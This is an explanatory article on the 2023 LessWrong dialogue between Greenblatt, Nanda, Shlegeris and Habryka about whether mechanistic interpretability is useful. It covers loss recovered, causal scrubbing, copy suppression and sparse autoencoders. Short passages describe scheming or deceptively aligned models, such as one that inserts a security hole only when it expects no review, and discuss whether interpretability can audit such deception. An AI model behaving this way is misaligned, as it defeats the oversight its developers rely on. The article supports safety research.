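# "How useful is mechanistic interpretability?": the December 2023 LessWrong dialogue and how its arguments have fared

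## What was the dialogue, and where did its participants start?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a modern language model until it predicts text well. Developers do not write the rules the model follows, and nobody knows beforehand what methods the numbers will encode. Researchers look for those methods in the finished model, roughly as an engineer might recover a chip's design from its wiring. Many of them hope to make AI safer this way, for instance by checking whether a model that behaves well does so for the reasons its developers intended. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has estimated that the field grew from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds within five years. *Open Problems in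 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, includes staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard among its authors.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is a written conversation between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, published on 1 December 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worked at Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation that had tried interpretability research and lost confidence in it. Shlegeris had led that research, according to an earlier episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, and had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before that. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was about to supervise a new group of trainees from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI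 safety research. Habryka, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, moderated and edited the dialogue.

The dialogue format was only a few months old. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) had presented it as a space where a few invited people write to one another in public, each able to see what the others are typing. This dialogue reads like a chat log, with several threads running side by side. Readers gave it 168 points and 57 comments. A member of the LessWrong team who posts as kave "curated" it, meaning selected it for wider attention. In kave's experience, many people believed that mechanistic interpretability was the part of safety research making real progress, so kave thought careful arguments to the contrary were worth reading. But kave also expressed "some hesitation" because the best material was scattered through the conversation and no topic was discussed deeply or concretely enough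 for a reader to think the claims through. The complaint is fair, since several of the most important claims are made in one-line remarks.

The participants wanted slightly different things. Greenblatt hoped either to agree on a few core claims or to find a crux, a point on which changing one's mind would change one's conclusion. Nanda mostly wanted an excuse to form more coherent views, and ideally wanted concrete projects to give the MATS trainees. Shlegeris was blunter, telling Nanda that the Redwood arguments had immediate implications for what Nanda and the trainees should work on.

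### Some basic concepts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and update the list layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions. In "Maria wrapped the vase because it was fragile", a head might carry information about the vase to the position of "it". A neuron combines the numbers at a single position into one output, which might be high on French text and close to zero on everything else.

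Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and researchers average this over a large body of text. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", and "Paris" does come next, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. With a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11.

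Ablation means replacing a component's output, for example with its average over many texts, to see how much the model depended on it. If ablating one neuron raises the loss on French text from 2.0 to 2.6 and doesn't change the loss on English text, then the neuron matters for French. This result doesn't show what the neuron computes, and much of the dialogue is about how to get from the first kind of knowledge to the second.

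A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers interpret as representing one concept, such as "this text is in French". Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles, but three arrows fit on it at 120 degrees to one another. If each arrow represents a concept and the three concepts rarely occur together, the activations usually still indicate which one is present. This overlap makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because each takes part in several features.

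A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples. For example, a probe trained on the activations for a thousand true and a thousand false statements learns the weighted sum that best separates the two groups, and researchers can then use it to classify new statements. The participants use both "scheming" and "deceptive alignment" to mean that a model pretends to be aligned while it pursues other goals. A scheming model might put a security hole in its code only when it expects no review.

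### What counts as mechanistic interpretability

Greenblatt opened by defining mechanistic interpretability as the part of interpretability that uses "bottom-up or reverse engineering approaches", and Nanda accepted this definition. In these approaches, researchers match small components, such as neurons or circuits of them, to parts of an algorithm that a person can understand, and then work upward to an understanding of the whole.

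This definition leaves out much of the work on models' internals. A probe for false statements, for example, reads a model's activations without explaining how they arise. When a commenter gave an AI lie detector as an example of a practical goal for the field, Greenblatt replied that the work in question was not mechanistic interpretability under this definition. The distinction matters because the two Redwood researchers were sceptical only of work that fell within the definition. Greenblatt thought that higher-level interpretability was promising, and so were methods that use a model's internals without understanding them. One could come to trust such a method by seeing it work in a variety of circumstances. Nanda expected that good methods of this kind existed, but he had no confidence in any particular one and would have wanted to check them with mechanistic work.

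### The opening positions

Greenblatt called the field's current work "very far from being useful". Anthropic's recent results with dictionary learning, a method for finding features, had been a positive surprise, but Greenblatt still thought the field explained little of what models do. Greenblatt also saw no plausible way for mechanistic interpretability to solve the central problems of safety, such as auditing a model for deception or supervising a model whose actions people can no longer follow. Even so, Greenblatt thought it reasonable to bet some resources on the field, since it is hard to be confident that a young field will fail. Greenblatt was willing to support subsidising the work before it can compete with other methods, which the dialogue calls industrial policy, provided that somebody eventually compares them.

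Shlegeris wanted Nanda's trainees either to use model internals, mechanistically or otherwise, for something immediately useful, or to try to show that the field's most ambitious hopes are achievable. He thought the first kind of work would make the field healthier because outsiders can judge it in simple ways. He did not want more work that extends middling results to larger models.

Nanda conceded the main factual point, that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability itself. The participants disagreed about how to interpret this. Nanda hesitated to say "very far", because any field's path is uncertain, and thought an explanation could be useful if it captured an important part of what a model does, or just the gist. Nanda's main argument was that models visibly have structure. If the insides of a network had turned out to be an incomprehensible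 mess, researchers would not have found induction heads (attention heads said to continue repeated patterns) or a neuron that responds to French. Nanda added that models also seem very messy in many ways, and admitted not knowing how to reconcile the two impressions.

This claim is weaker than it may sound. Greenblatt strongly agreed that models have more structure than random ones would, but thought this standard was too low. Shlegeris went further and denied that the two examples were what Nanda thought they were.

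Some of the difference was temperamental. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026, Shlegeris described Nanda as someone who wants to write papers that show something good happening, and called this constructive. The Redwood researchers were more inclined to set a goal in advance and then complain when the work missed it. Shlegeris said they lost confidence in about December 2022, during a week's break in an interpretability bootcamp Redwood was running. In the first half of 2023 they looked for problems where access to a model's internals should give an advantage, and grew more insistent on trying the simplest method first.

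### Does research need a theory of change?

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which research will lead to the result people want. Nanda asked if the real disagreement might be whether a research approach needs a carefully worked-out theory of change, reasoned backwards from the goal, or only needs to seem promising and get some feedback from reality along the way.

Shlegeris thought research should have either a way of staying empirically grounded, most easily by being useful for some task and getting better at it over time, or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful. He did not ask for a full theory of change. Greenblatt was even more permissive, and thought it was fine, "maybe great", for many researchers to ignore the question as long as some people in the field kept it in mind. So nobody in the dialogue defended the strict position that Nanda had described. The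 participants still disagreed about whether mechanistic interpretability was getting the feedback from reality that Nanda was relying on.

Greenblatt pointed to a harsher treatment of the same question, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which had appeared that August. It began as a critique of Nanda's list of twenty theories of impact. Segerie argued that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. For example, Nanda had suggested that interpretability might help predict future systems, citing the discovery that models can suddenly gain an ability during training. Segerie answered that researchers had found the jump by testing whether models could copy random strings of tokens, and that interpretability had added only the finding that induction heads appeared at the same time.

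Segerie thought the tools were hopelessly immature for dealing with deception. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability technology, of which only the top two offered any defence against a deceptive model, and Segerie put the field at level two. Segerie also borrowed Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when it is inspected, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't plan for someday finding itself in a jungle. Enumerative safety, the hope of listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones, wouldn't help either, in Segerie's view, because a feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun.

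The post had discouraged Greenblatt from writing something similar, but Greenblatt thought Segerie had wrongly extended a justified pessimism about mechanistic interpretability to more modest hopes for understanding models' internals. Greenblatt also thought Segerie should have stressed that very speculative bets can deserve some resources even without a clear theory of change. In an August comment on the post, Greenblatt argued that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. Researchers would need to be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and understand it very well. Greenblatt estimated that the full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Higher-level methods, in Greenblatt's view, had a clearer route to usefulness and did not need success on that scale.

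Others rejected Segerie's way of reasoning altogether. Richard Ngo replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that safety researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from desired outcomes. He did agree that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also avoided planning backwards in detail, but he liked practical tasks because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them. His reason is close to the first of the two grounds that Shlegeris would accept. The commenter abramdemski observed that much of the post amounts to saying that existing work is unimpressive, which is not a reason to avoid doing better work.

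About a year and a half later, Segerie reviewed the post claim by claim. Segerie was still happy to have written it, but now thought interpretability more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders (the tool used in dictionary learning) and representation engineering, which controls a model by manipulating its activations. Segerie largely withdrew the warning that publishing interpretability research would be dangerous because it would help people build more capable AI. Segerie also thought it was now a little too strong to call auditing deception with interpretability "out of reach", and preferred to say that auditing without interpretability is much simpler. But Segerie still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Segerie mentioned one possible exception, a company's report that sparse autoencoders had steered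 a model more precisely than other methods, but thought this might still be a toy example. Representation engineering and simple probes, which had also impressed Segerie, fall outside Greenblatt's definition, which supports Greenblatt's objection that the original post was too broad.

Nanda's position later moved towards the one Shlegeris had argued for. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that focused projects start from a theory of change and measure progress on a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time. The team aims for two weeks, after which researchers should look for an objective test of what they have found and move on if there is none. The team does not present this as a universal rule. It describes a group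 at Anthropic under Jack Lindsey that spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and only later arrived at testable results. The team concedes that setting tasks at the start might have led that project nowhere.

### How the dialogue closed

The conversation ended because time ran out, partway through a discussion of possible projects. Greenblatt was "somewhat sad" that the participants had reached neither a consensus nor a crux on several claims that seemed important. He suggested a second dialogue on a single topic, but doubted whether it would be worth the effort. Nanda also regretted the lack of conclusions, but singled out one argument as particularly interesting. It concerns loss recovered, which measures how much of the damage from ablating a component is undone when researchers replace the component with what their explanation says it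 does. According to the argument, an explanation needs to recover about 99% of the loss, because the last percent or two is all that separates GPT-4 from its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Greenblatt feared that researchers who recovered less might be explaining only the parts of the model that had never been a safety concern.

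## How much of a model must an explanation account for?

To argue about whether anyone had understood a given attention head, Nanda and the Redwood researchers needed a way to score explanations, and the score they used was loss recovered. Computing it takes three runs of the model on the same text: one with the model intact, one with the component ablated, and one in which the component outputs whatever the explanation predicts. Then

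loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with explanation) ÷ (ablated loss − intact loss)

Ablating the neuron in the earlier example raises the loss on French text from 2.0 to 2.6. If replacing its output with a fixed high value on all French text brings the loss down to 2.3, the explanation "this neuron detects French" recovers 0.3 of the 0.6 increase, or 50%. The score is negative if the replacement raises the loss more than the ablation did. It also depends on the kind of ablation. If setting the neuron to zero raises the loss more than setting it to its average value, the same loss under the replacement gives a higher score when measured against zero ablation.

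Explained variance is a different measure, although people sometimes quote the two together. It describes how closely a reconstruction matches the original activations. To compute it, one divides the reconstruction's squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracts the result from one. A reconstruction could capture 95% of the variance and still omit a small component that the model's predictions depend on, so *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports reconstruction error and loss recovered separately.

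### Redwood's test of induction heads

Redwood's test of explanations, causal scrubbing, is based on the fact that an explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, researchers should be able to replace its activation on 5 with its activation on 8 and get the same result. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the replacements that an explanation permits, then measures the loss.

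Redwood applied this to the two apparent induction heads of a small two-layer, attention-only model. On the standard account, such heads help the model predict "ley" after "Mrs. Durs" when "Mr. Dursley" appeared earlier in the text. A head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so the first "ley" is marked "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head searches for a position marked "urs", finds the first "ley" and copies it as the prediction. The query is what the head searches for, the key is what each earlier position offers for matching, and the value is what the head copies. On this account, queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and keys depend only on the head that marks the previous token.

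The researchers scored the model on tokens after which induction tends to be especially useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When they replaced the two induction heads' outputs with outputs from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213, a gap of 0.053. The table gives the percentage of this gap that each explanation closed, with queries, keys and values scrubbed separately and then all together.

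| Account of the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average behaviour of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves the most variable first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| More specific version of the previous account | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

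Each piece of the standard account looks respectable on its own, but scrubbing everything together left the model with a loss of about 0.194, much closer to the ablated model than to the intact one. The heads also used several preceding tokens and a variety of routes through the first layer. The researchers found the 91% account less satisfying than it sounds because it left several heads alone and so claimed less about the mechanism. They then assumed that three of these heads in effect attend only to the current token, which made the account more specific but lowered the figure by five points.

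Shlegeris based his claim in the dialogue that our world doesn't have induction heads, meaning heads that the hypothesis "they do induction" explains well, on these results. He first suggested that the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda thought this "crazy low" and proposed replacing the heads with Python code that does strict induction and comparing the result with mean ablation. Shlegeris guessed 10–20% for that test, and Greenblatt agreed, citing the causal scrubbing results. But the published figure for the standard account is 35%, and nobody in the dialogue explained the difference. Some gap is unsurprising, because Redwood had selected tokens that favour induction and had swapped in activations from other texts instead of averages.

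The simple account is inadequate on either number. But the account that recovered 86% is still recognisably a messier form of induction, so "induction heads don't exist" is too strong a summary. Nanda had claimed that heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters continue repeated random tokens, and that this behaviour comes in many variants, but not that the heads did nothing else.

Causal scrubbing is known to accept some wrong explanations. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested it on small hand-built programs whose correct explanations were known. One program is supposed to report whether two bits differ, but it outputs the first bit and is wrong in half the cases. The false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit recovers 100% of the loss, because the swaps correct as many answers as they spoil. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between procedures that give the same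 outputs, such as two algorithms for sorting a list. Since both flaws let wrong explanations pass, neither explains why the standard account of induction scored poorly.

Deciding what a score like 35% means is harder. Some months after the work came out, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. He could only call explanations with much lower scores partially correct, and he didn't know if that was good enough for making AI safe.

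### Why Redwood left interpretability

Shlegeris had become more definite by January 2024, when he reviewed causal scrubbing. He wrote that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon the field a few months later. He was glad of that and wished Redwood had never worked on interpretability at all. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. He also thought few people had adopted causal scrubbing because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. A commenter objected that the method had been useful on tiny models, where an existing explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up well.

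In their 2026 podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt confirm this account but describe the scrubbing results as only one of several causes. Greenblatt had also spent a long time on an unpublished study of how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He chose this behaviour because it accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss, whereas interpretability researchers tend to pick behaviours that look easy to explain. He found a great many small heuristics. Individual words pushed the prediction one way or the other, pairs of words corrected the first estimate, and further terms adjusted those corrections. Greenblatt saw no obvious way to reproduce the result except by training another model. He concluded that researchers often show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour and then call it the mechanism, without checking how much of the effect it explains.

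This is a recollection of unpublished work on very small models, some with an unusual architecture, so it is weak evidence by itself. Greenblatt did say that larger models mostly don't improve the situation, though in some ways they do. On the podcast, Shlegeris also expressed a regret that doesn't appear in the review. He thought that if Redwood was going to do interpretability at all, its researchers should have worked more like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting it. He now believes interpretability research may be worthwhile for reasons other than Redwood's original ones.

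### The copy suppression head

Nanda's best counterexample was an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which Nanda co-wrote, argued that the head mainly does one thing on ordinary text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which helps the model predict "war" instead.

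To test this, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and within that output only the part that lowers the score of the same token. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence, or how far the model's predicted probabilities move. Nanda quoted this in the dialogue as 77% of loss recovered, but the figure for average loss is 82%. It is only 45% if one counts every change in loss, whether up or down. The researchers attribute this lower figure to the many cases in which the head is not very useful to the model. They were also surprised to find that the head hurts almost as many predictions as it helps.

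Nanda also mentioned 30–40% for a more specific explanation, which assumes that the head's attention depends only on the model's current prediction of each word. McDougall and colleagues give 25% for the simplest version of that test. They reach 61% after they include related word forms and fit two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and they say that the head has other important functions. The 77% partly reflects a lenient test, since many other heads in the last three layers also kept more than half of their effect under the same kind of ablation, though none kept as much as this one.

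Shlegeris replied that 30–40% was not what he would call a complete explanation, and that the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability". Nanda had already offered different evidence. As far as Nanda knew, the paper's search through cases where the head was especially useful had found none in which it helped by doing something else. This suggests that copy suppression is the head's main useful job. It doesn't show that anyone could replace the head with the explanation and keep the model's performance, which is what Shlegeris wanted.

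### The argument for 99%

Shlegeris defended this high standard by arguing that loss recovered mostly reflects how well an explanation covers easy things. A model gets a large part of its performance from basic syntax and common phrases, and in loss, even GPT-2 Small is most of the way from an ablated model to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. An explanation can therefore score very well without covering anything that makes the better model more capable.

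Suppose that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7.0, a weak model 3.0, a good model 2.1 and the best model 2.0. The difference between the word-frequency baseline and the best model is 5.0. The weak model recovers 4.0 of that difference, or 80%, and the good model recovers 4.9, or 98%. An explanation of the best model that recovers 90% has a loss of 2.5, which is worse than the good model's. Such an explanation might cover only abilities that the good model already has.

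Greenblatt put the threshold at about 98%, with GPT-3.5 as the good model and GPT-4 as the best. He called the calculation behind his target of roughly 99% napkin math and said he ought to double-check the numbers. Nanda suggested instead measuring how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris pointed out that this only rescales the score. In the invented example, the good model's 98% becomes 90% when the weak model is the baseline, and one still has to decide what score is high enough.

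Greenblatt's argument is sound but limited. He conceded that a 90% explanation might well include much that is specific to GPT-4, but argued that one can't tell from the score whether it does. This matters most for certifying that a whole model is safe, and less for understanding one behaviour.

### Replies to the 99% argument

Nanda found the argument compelling but thought most of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. Nanda cited research in which larger models differed from smaller ones mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, but that research used models much smaller than GPT-3.5. If Nanda is right, average loss over web text is a poor measure, and researchers should score explanations on the places that matter. Nobody had scored the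 explanations available in 2023 this way, so Nanda's objection doesn't show that they were adequate.

Arthur Conmy, a lead author on the copy suppression paper, made a similar point in the comments, saying that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge explanations on narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed. He had suggested that GPT-4 might solve 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 20%, so an explanation of GPT-4 that reached 40% would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacks. But he expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, since a program usually fails if any part of it is wrong. Shlegeris proposed that Nanda's trainees try something similar by adding an explanation derived from a large model to a small one and seeing if it closed 80% of the gap between them, though he and Greenblatt expected the trainees to fail.

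Conmy also thought a new model's dangerous abilities might arrive in a sudden jump. An explanation could then lose quite a lot of performance and still do better than the previous model. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted that it would matter much.

Nanda's other objection was that any ablation puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. It may upset the scaling of activations, or remove one of two heads that partly cancel each other, so some of the lost performance may come from the disturbance rather than from a wrong explanation. Shlegeris didn't see why anyone should assume this. McDougall and colleagues later provided some independent evidence for it. When they ablated certain heads, later heads changed their behaviour and partly made up for the loss. Copy suppression accounted for 39% of this self-repair on one narrow task. This shows that ablations have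 side effects, but not how much they lower the score of a correct explanation. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around an explanation, which might remove some of the distortion. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half contained a different algorithm.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted 99% as a reasonable everyday standard and thought it was obvious how to reach it. He said researchers should look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the model, and keep working on whatever their explanation leaves out until it meets the standard. Rohin Shah replied that people had tried this. He said that with existing methods, an explanation that reaches 99% has to include a large fraction of the model and is no longer simple. Shah suspected that models really are that messy, while Wentworth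 blamed primitive methods. Nanda hoped that the mess came from superposition and that better tools would clear it up, but doubted that even these would reach the precision Shlegeris wanted. Shlegeris thought this hope was coherent but said it needed a separate argument because the existing results didn't support it. Shah was still optimistic about the field because he wasn't convinced that useful work requires 99%.

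### Measuring explanations in training compute

Greenblatt had suggested a better unit than percentages, which was the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as a model partly replaced by an explanation. Six months later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied this measure to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations at one layer, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations in place of the originals. The reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that set the activations to zero, but the resulting model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

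Both figures describe the same experiment. Setting all the activations at that layer to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed so far, which raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks excellent by comparison. This supports the worry behind the 99% argument, although Greenblatt's own threshold used a much less drastic baseline, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The experiment is also an easy test of interpretability in one respect, because it measures only whether the features preserve the information the model uses, not whether anyone understands them.

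Paulo and Belrose (2025) added that requirement in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They took Pythia 160M, a small open model with saved copies from many stages of training, and replaced one layer's feedforward network with a transcoder, a network that imitates it using only a few features at a time. This alone reduced the model's performance to that of a copy trained on 25% of the data. Inserting a sparse autoencoder instead reduced it to that of a copy trained on about 10%. They then had one language model write a one-sentence explanation of each transcoder feature, and another use the explanation to predict how active the feature would be on new text. When these predictions replaced the real values, the model performed like a copy trained on 10–15% of the data, about the same as when the layer's output was set to zero.

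The explanations failed mostly because they were too broad. The transcoder has 32,768 features, but only 32 are active at a time. Even if the predictions were right about 99% of the inactive features, they would wrongly switch on more than 300. The actual figure was around 80%, so thousands were wrongly switched on, and correcting for this also switched off many features that should have been active. Paulo and Belrose used a small model to make the predictions and short, automatically generated explanations, so a better model and better explanations would presumably score higher. In the dialogue, Greenblatt had asked for a similar measurement using very careful explanations written in English. This experiment was a simpler version, and its result was far from 99%.

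Progress since then is difficult to judge, partly because the measures are poor. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders and found that two fail so badly that researchers should stop using them. At some settings, scores on these two tests fell as training continued. No other test distinguished autoencoders as clearly as plain reconstruction error, which measures how well they copy activations, not whether a person can understand the features. Researchers also still use loss recovered with a baseline that inflates it. In July 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compared its reconstructions with replacing the activations with zeros, two years after Gao and colleagues had explained why this baseline makes even very poor reconstructions look good.

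## Does dictionary learning reveal the concepts a model uses?

In the dialogue, Nanda hoped that really good sparse autoencoders would clear up the messy results that superposition seems to cause. Shlegeris pointed out that those results themselves couldn't support this hope. The best evidence for it had come out two months earlier.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a vector of activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Each number measures how active one feature is, and each feature has its own direction, d, in the activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

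f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W, the offsets b and c, and the directions to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with λ setting the penalty's strength. Researchers choose λ but don't supply labels. After training, they look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to work out what those texts have in common.

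The penalty matters because a list with more features than the activations have dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways. For example, if an activation has length 2 and points the same way as the first of the three length-1 arrows at 120 degrees, the lists (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both rebuild it exactly, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first list and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature. The penalty also makes the feature's value slightly too small. If λ is 0.4, a value of 1.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a total of 0.76, which is lower than the 0.80 for the correct value of 2. Some later designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of features active.

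This objective rewards short descriptions of the activations, regardless of what the rest of the network does with them. Researchers have to find out separately whether the network uses the same description.

### What Anthropic found in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using eight billion activation vectors. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they focused on one with 4,096.

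One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. None of the 512 neurons responds specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

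The researchers chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to check for. To judge more typical features, one of them rated a sample of 162 features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The difference is large, but it comes from a single rater who was also an author.

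The 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and a dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Both figures are measured against setting the neurons' outputs to zero, which is a generous baseline. They are also weak evidence about how much researchers understood, because they measure the SAE's reconstruction rather than anyone's explanation of it. The ratings are better evidence for Nanda's view, since they suggest that much of the apparent mess in this small model came from looking at neurons instead of features.

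### Feature splitting and the French neuron

The same work also gave Greenblatt an argument. With 512 features, the SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Of the three base64 features, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

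Nanda had mentioned a neuron that responds to French as a sign that models have structure. Shlegeris thought it might instead do "something inexplicable, but only in cases where the text is in French". Greenblatt expected many neurons to look roughly like French neurons, and they couldn't all be doing the same thing. He thought that if researchers predicted the French neuron's value from the label "French" and subtracted the prediction from the real value, the remainder would contain much of what makes the neuron useful to the model. He cited feature splitting as support.

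Nanda agreed with all of this. There were several French neurons, some far more important than others, and the original study had tested them only on European Parliament text.

The base64 features support Greenblatt's point that a sensible label can miss what distinguishes one component from its neighbours. But researchers could understand what the label missed once they had a finer dictionary, as Nanda had hoped. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise them. On this view, "French" could be a fair summary of many finer features, and researchers wouldn't need to know the correct number of features in advance.

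### The animal-drawing network

Nanda argued in the comments that SAEs provide clear evidence of superposition. He reasoned that if an SAE has 16 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and half of those features are interpretable, then there are eight times as many meaningful directions as dimensions. Lucius Bushnaq replied with a thought experiment, and his comment received 124 points, the most of any on the dialogue.

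A hypothetical network draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty use these numbers to draw shapes. This second half has no concept of a giraffe. Given suitable values for the fifty numbers, it would draw a unicorn even though it had never been trained on one. An SAE trained on the second half would still probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". Anyone who wants to understand how the network draws has to study the fifty numbers, which the SAE has replaced with a list of animals.

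Bushnaq thought the sparsity penalty makes this mistake likely. Good summary variables can take any combination of values and are often all active at once, as temperature and volume are in physics, but the penalty discourages having many variables active together. Ordinary interventions might not expose the mistake. Pushing the activations in the "giraffe" direction would set all fifty numbers to giraffe-like values, and the network would draw a giraffe.

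The commenter nostalgebraist called this a great critique but thought it applied less well to language models, because the drawing network does the same task on every input, while a language model has a huge number of tasks and does roughly one at a time. A single set of variables for all those tasks would be enormous and mostly wasted on unlikely combinations, such as a text that is about an animal's height, in the Latin subjunctive and halfway through a piece of Rust code. The model can instead reuse the same activations for different tasks. Variables such as height would then be sparse because most texts don't involve drawing animals.

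nostalgebraist accepted that the penalty still pushes the SAE towards a list of animals within each task. The limited size of the dictionary pushes the other way, because an SAE that has to cover every task may have room for fifty drawing variables but not for a thousand animals. This is a reasonable defence of small dictionaries. It gets weaker as dictionaries grow, however, and making them larger is one of the usual ways to recover more of the loss.

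### Random networks and random seeds

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, restated Bushnaq's worry by asking whether SAEs pick up structure in the text or structure that the network has learned. Marks and two collaborators had partly tested this by training SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and on a version of it with random weights. The features from the random network looked bad. The most interesting ones each responded to a single token, and most of the rest were active on over 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern.

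Bricken and colleagues had obtained a similar result by shuffling their model's weights. They had also run an automated test in which a language model wrote an explanation of each feature and predicted the feature's activity from it. But as Greenblatt pointed out, features from the shuffled model had a higher median score on this test than features from the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to just one token, which made them easy to explain. When the researchers excluded such features, the real model's features scored higher.

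Later work made the problem with automated scores look more general. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reported similar overall scores for trained and random networks in several settings, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). So a high automated score is not by itself evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Even if a feature disappeared when researchers randomised the weights, that wouldn't answer Bushnaq's objection. The drawing network's fifty numbers are a product of training, so its "giraffe" feature could pass this test without being a concept the network uses.

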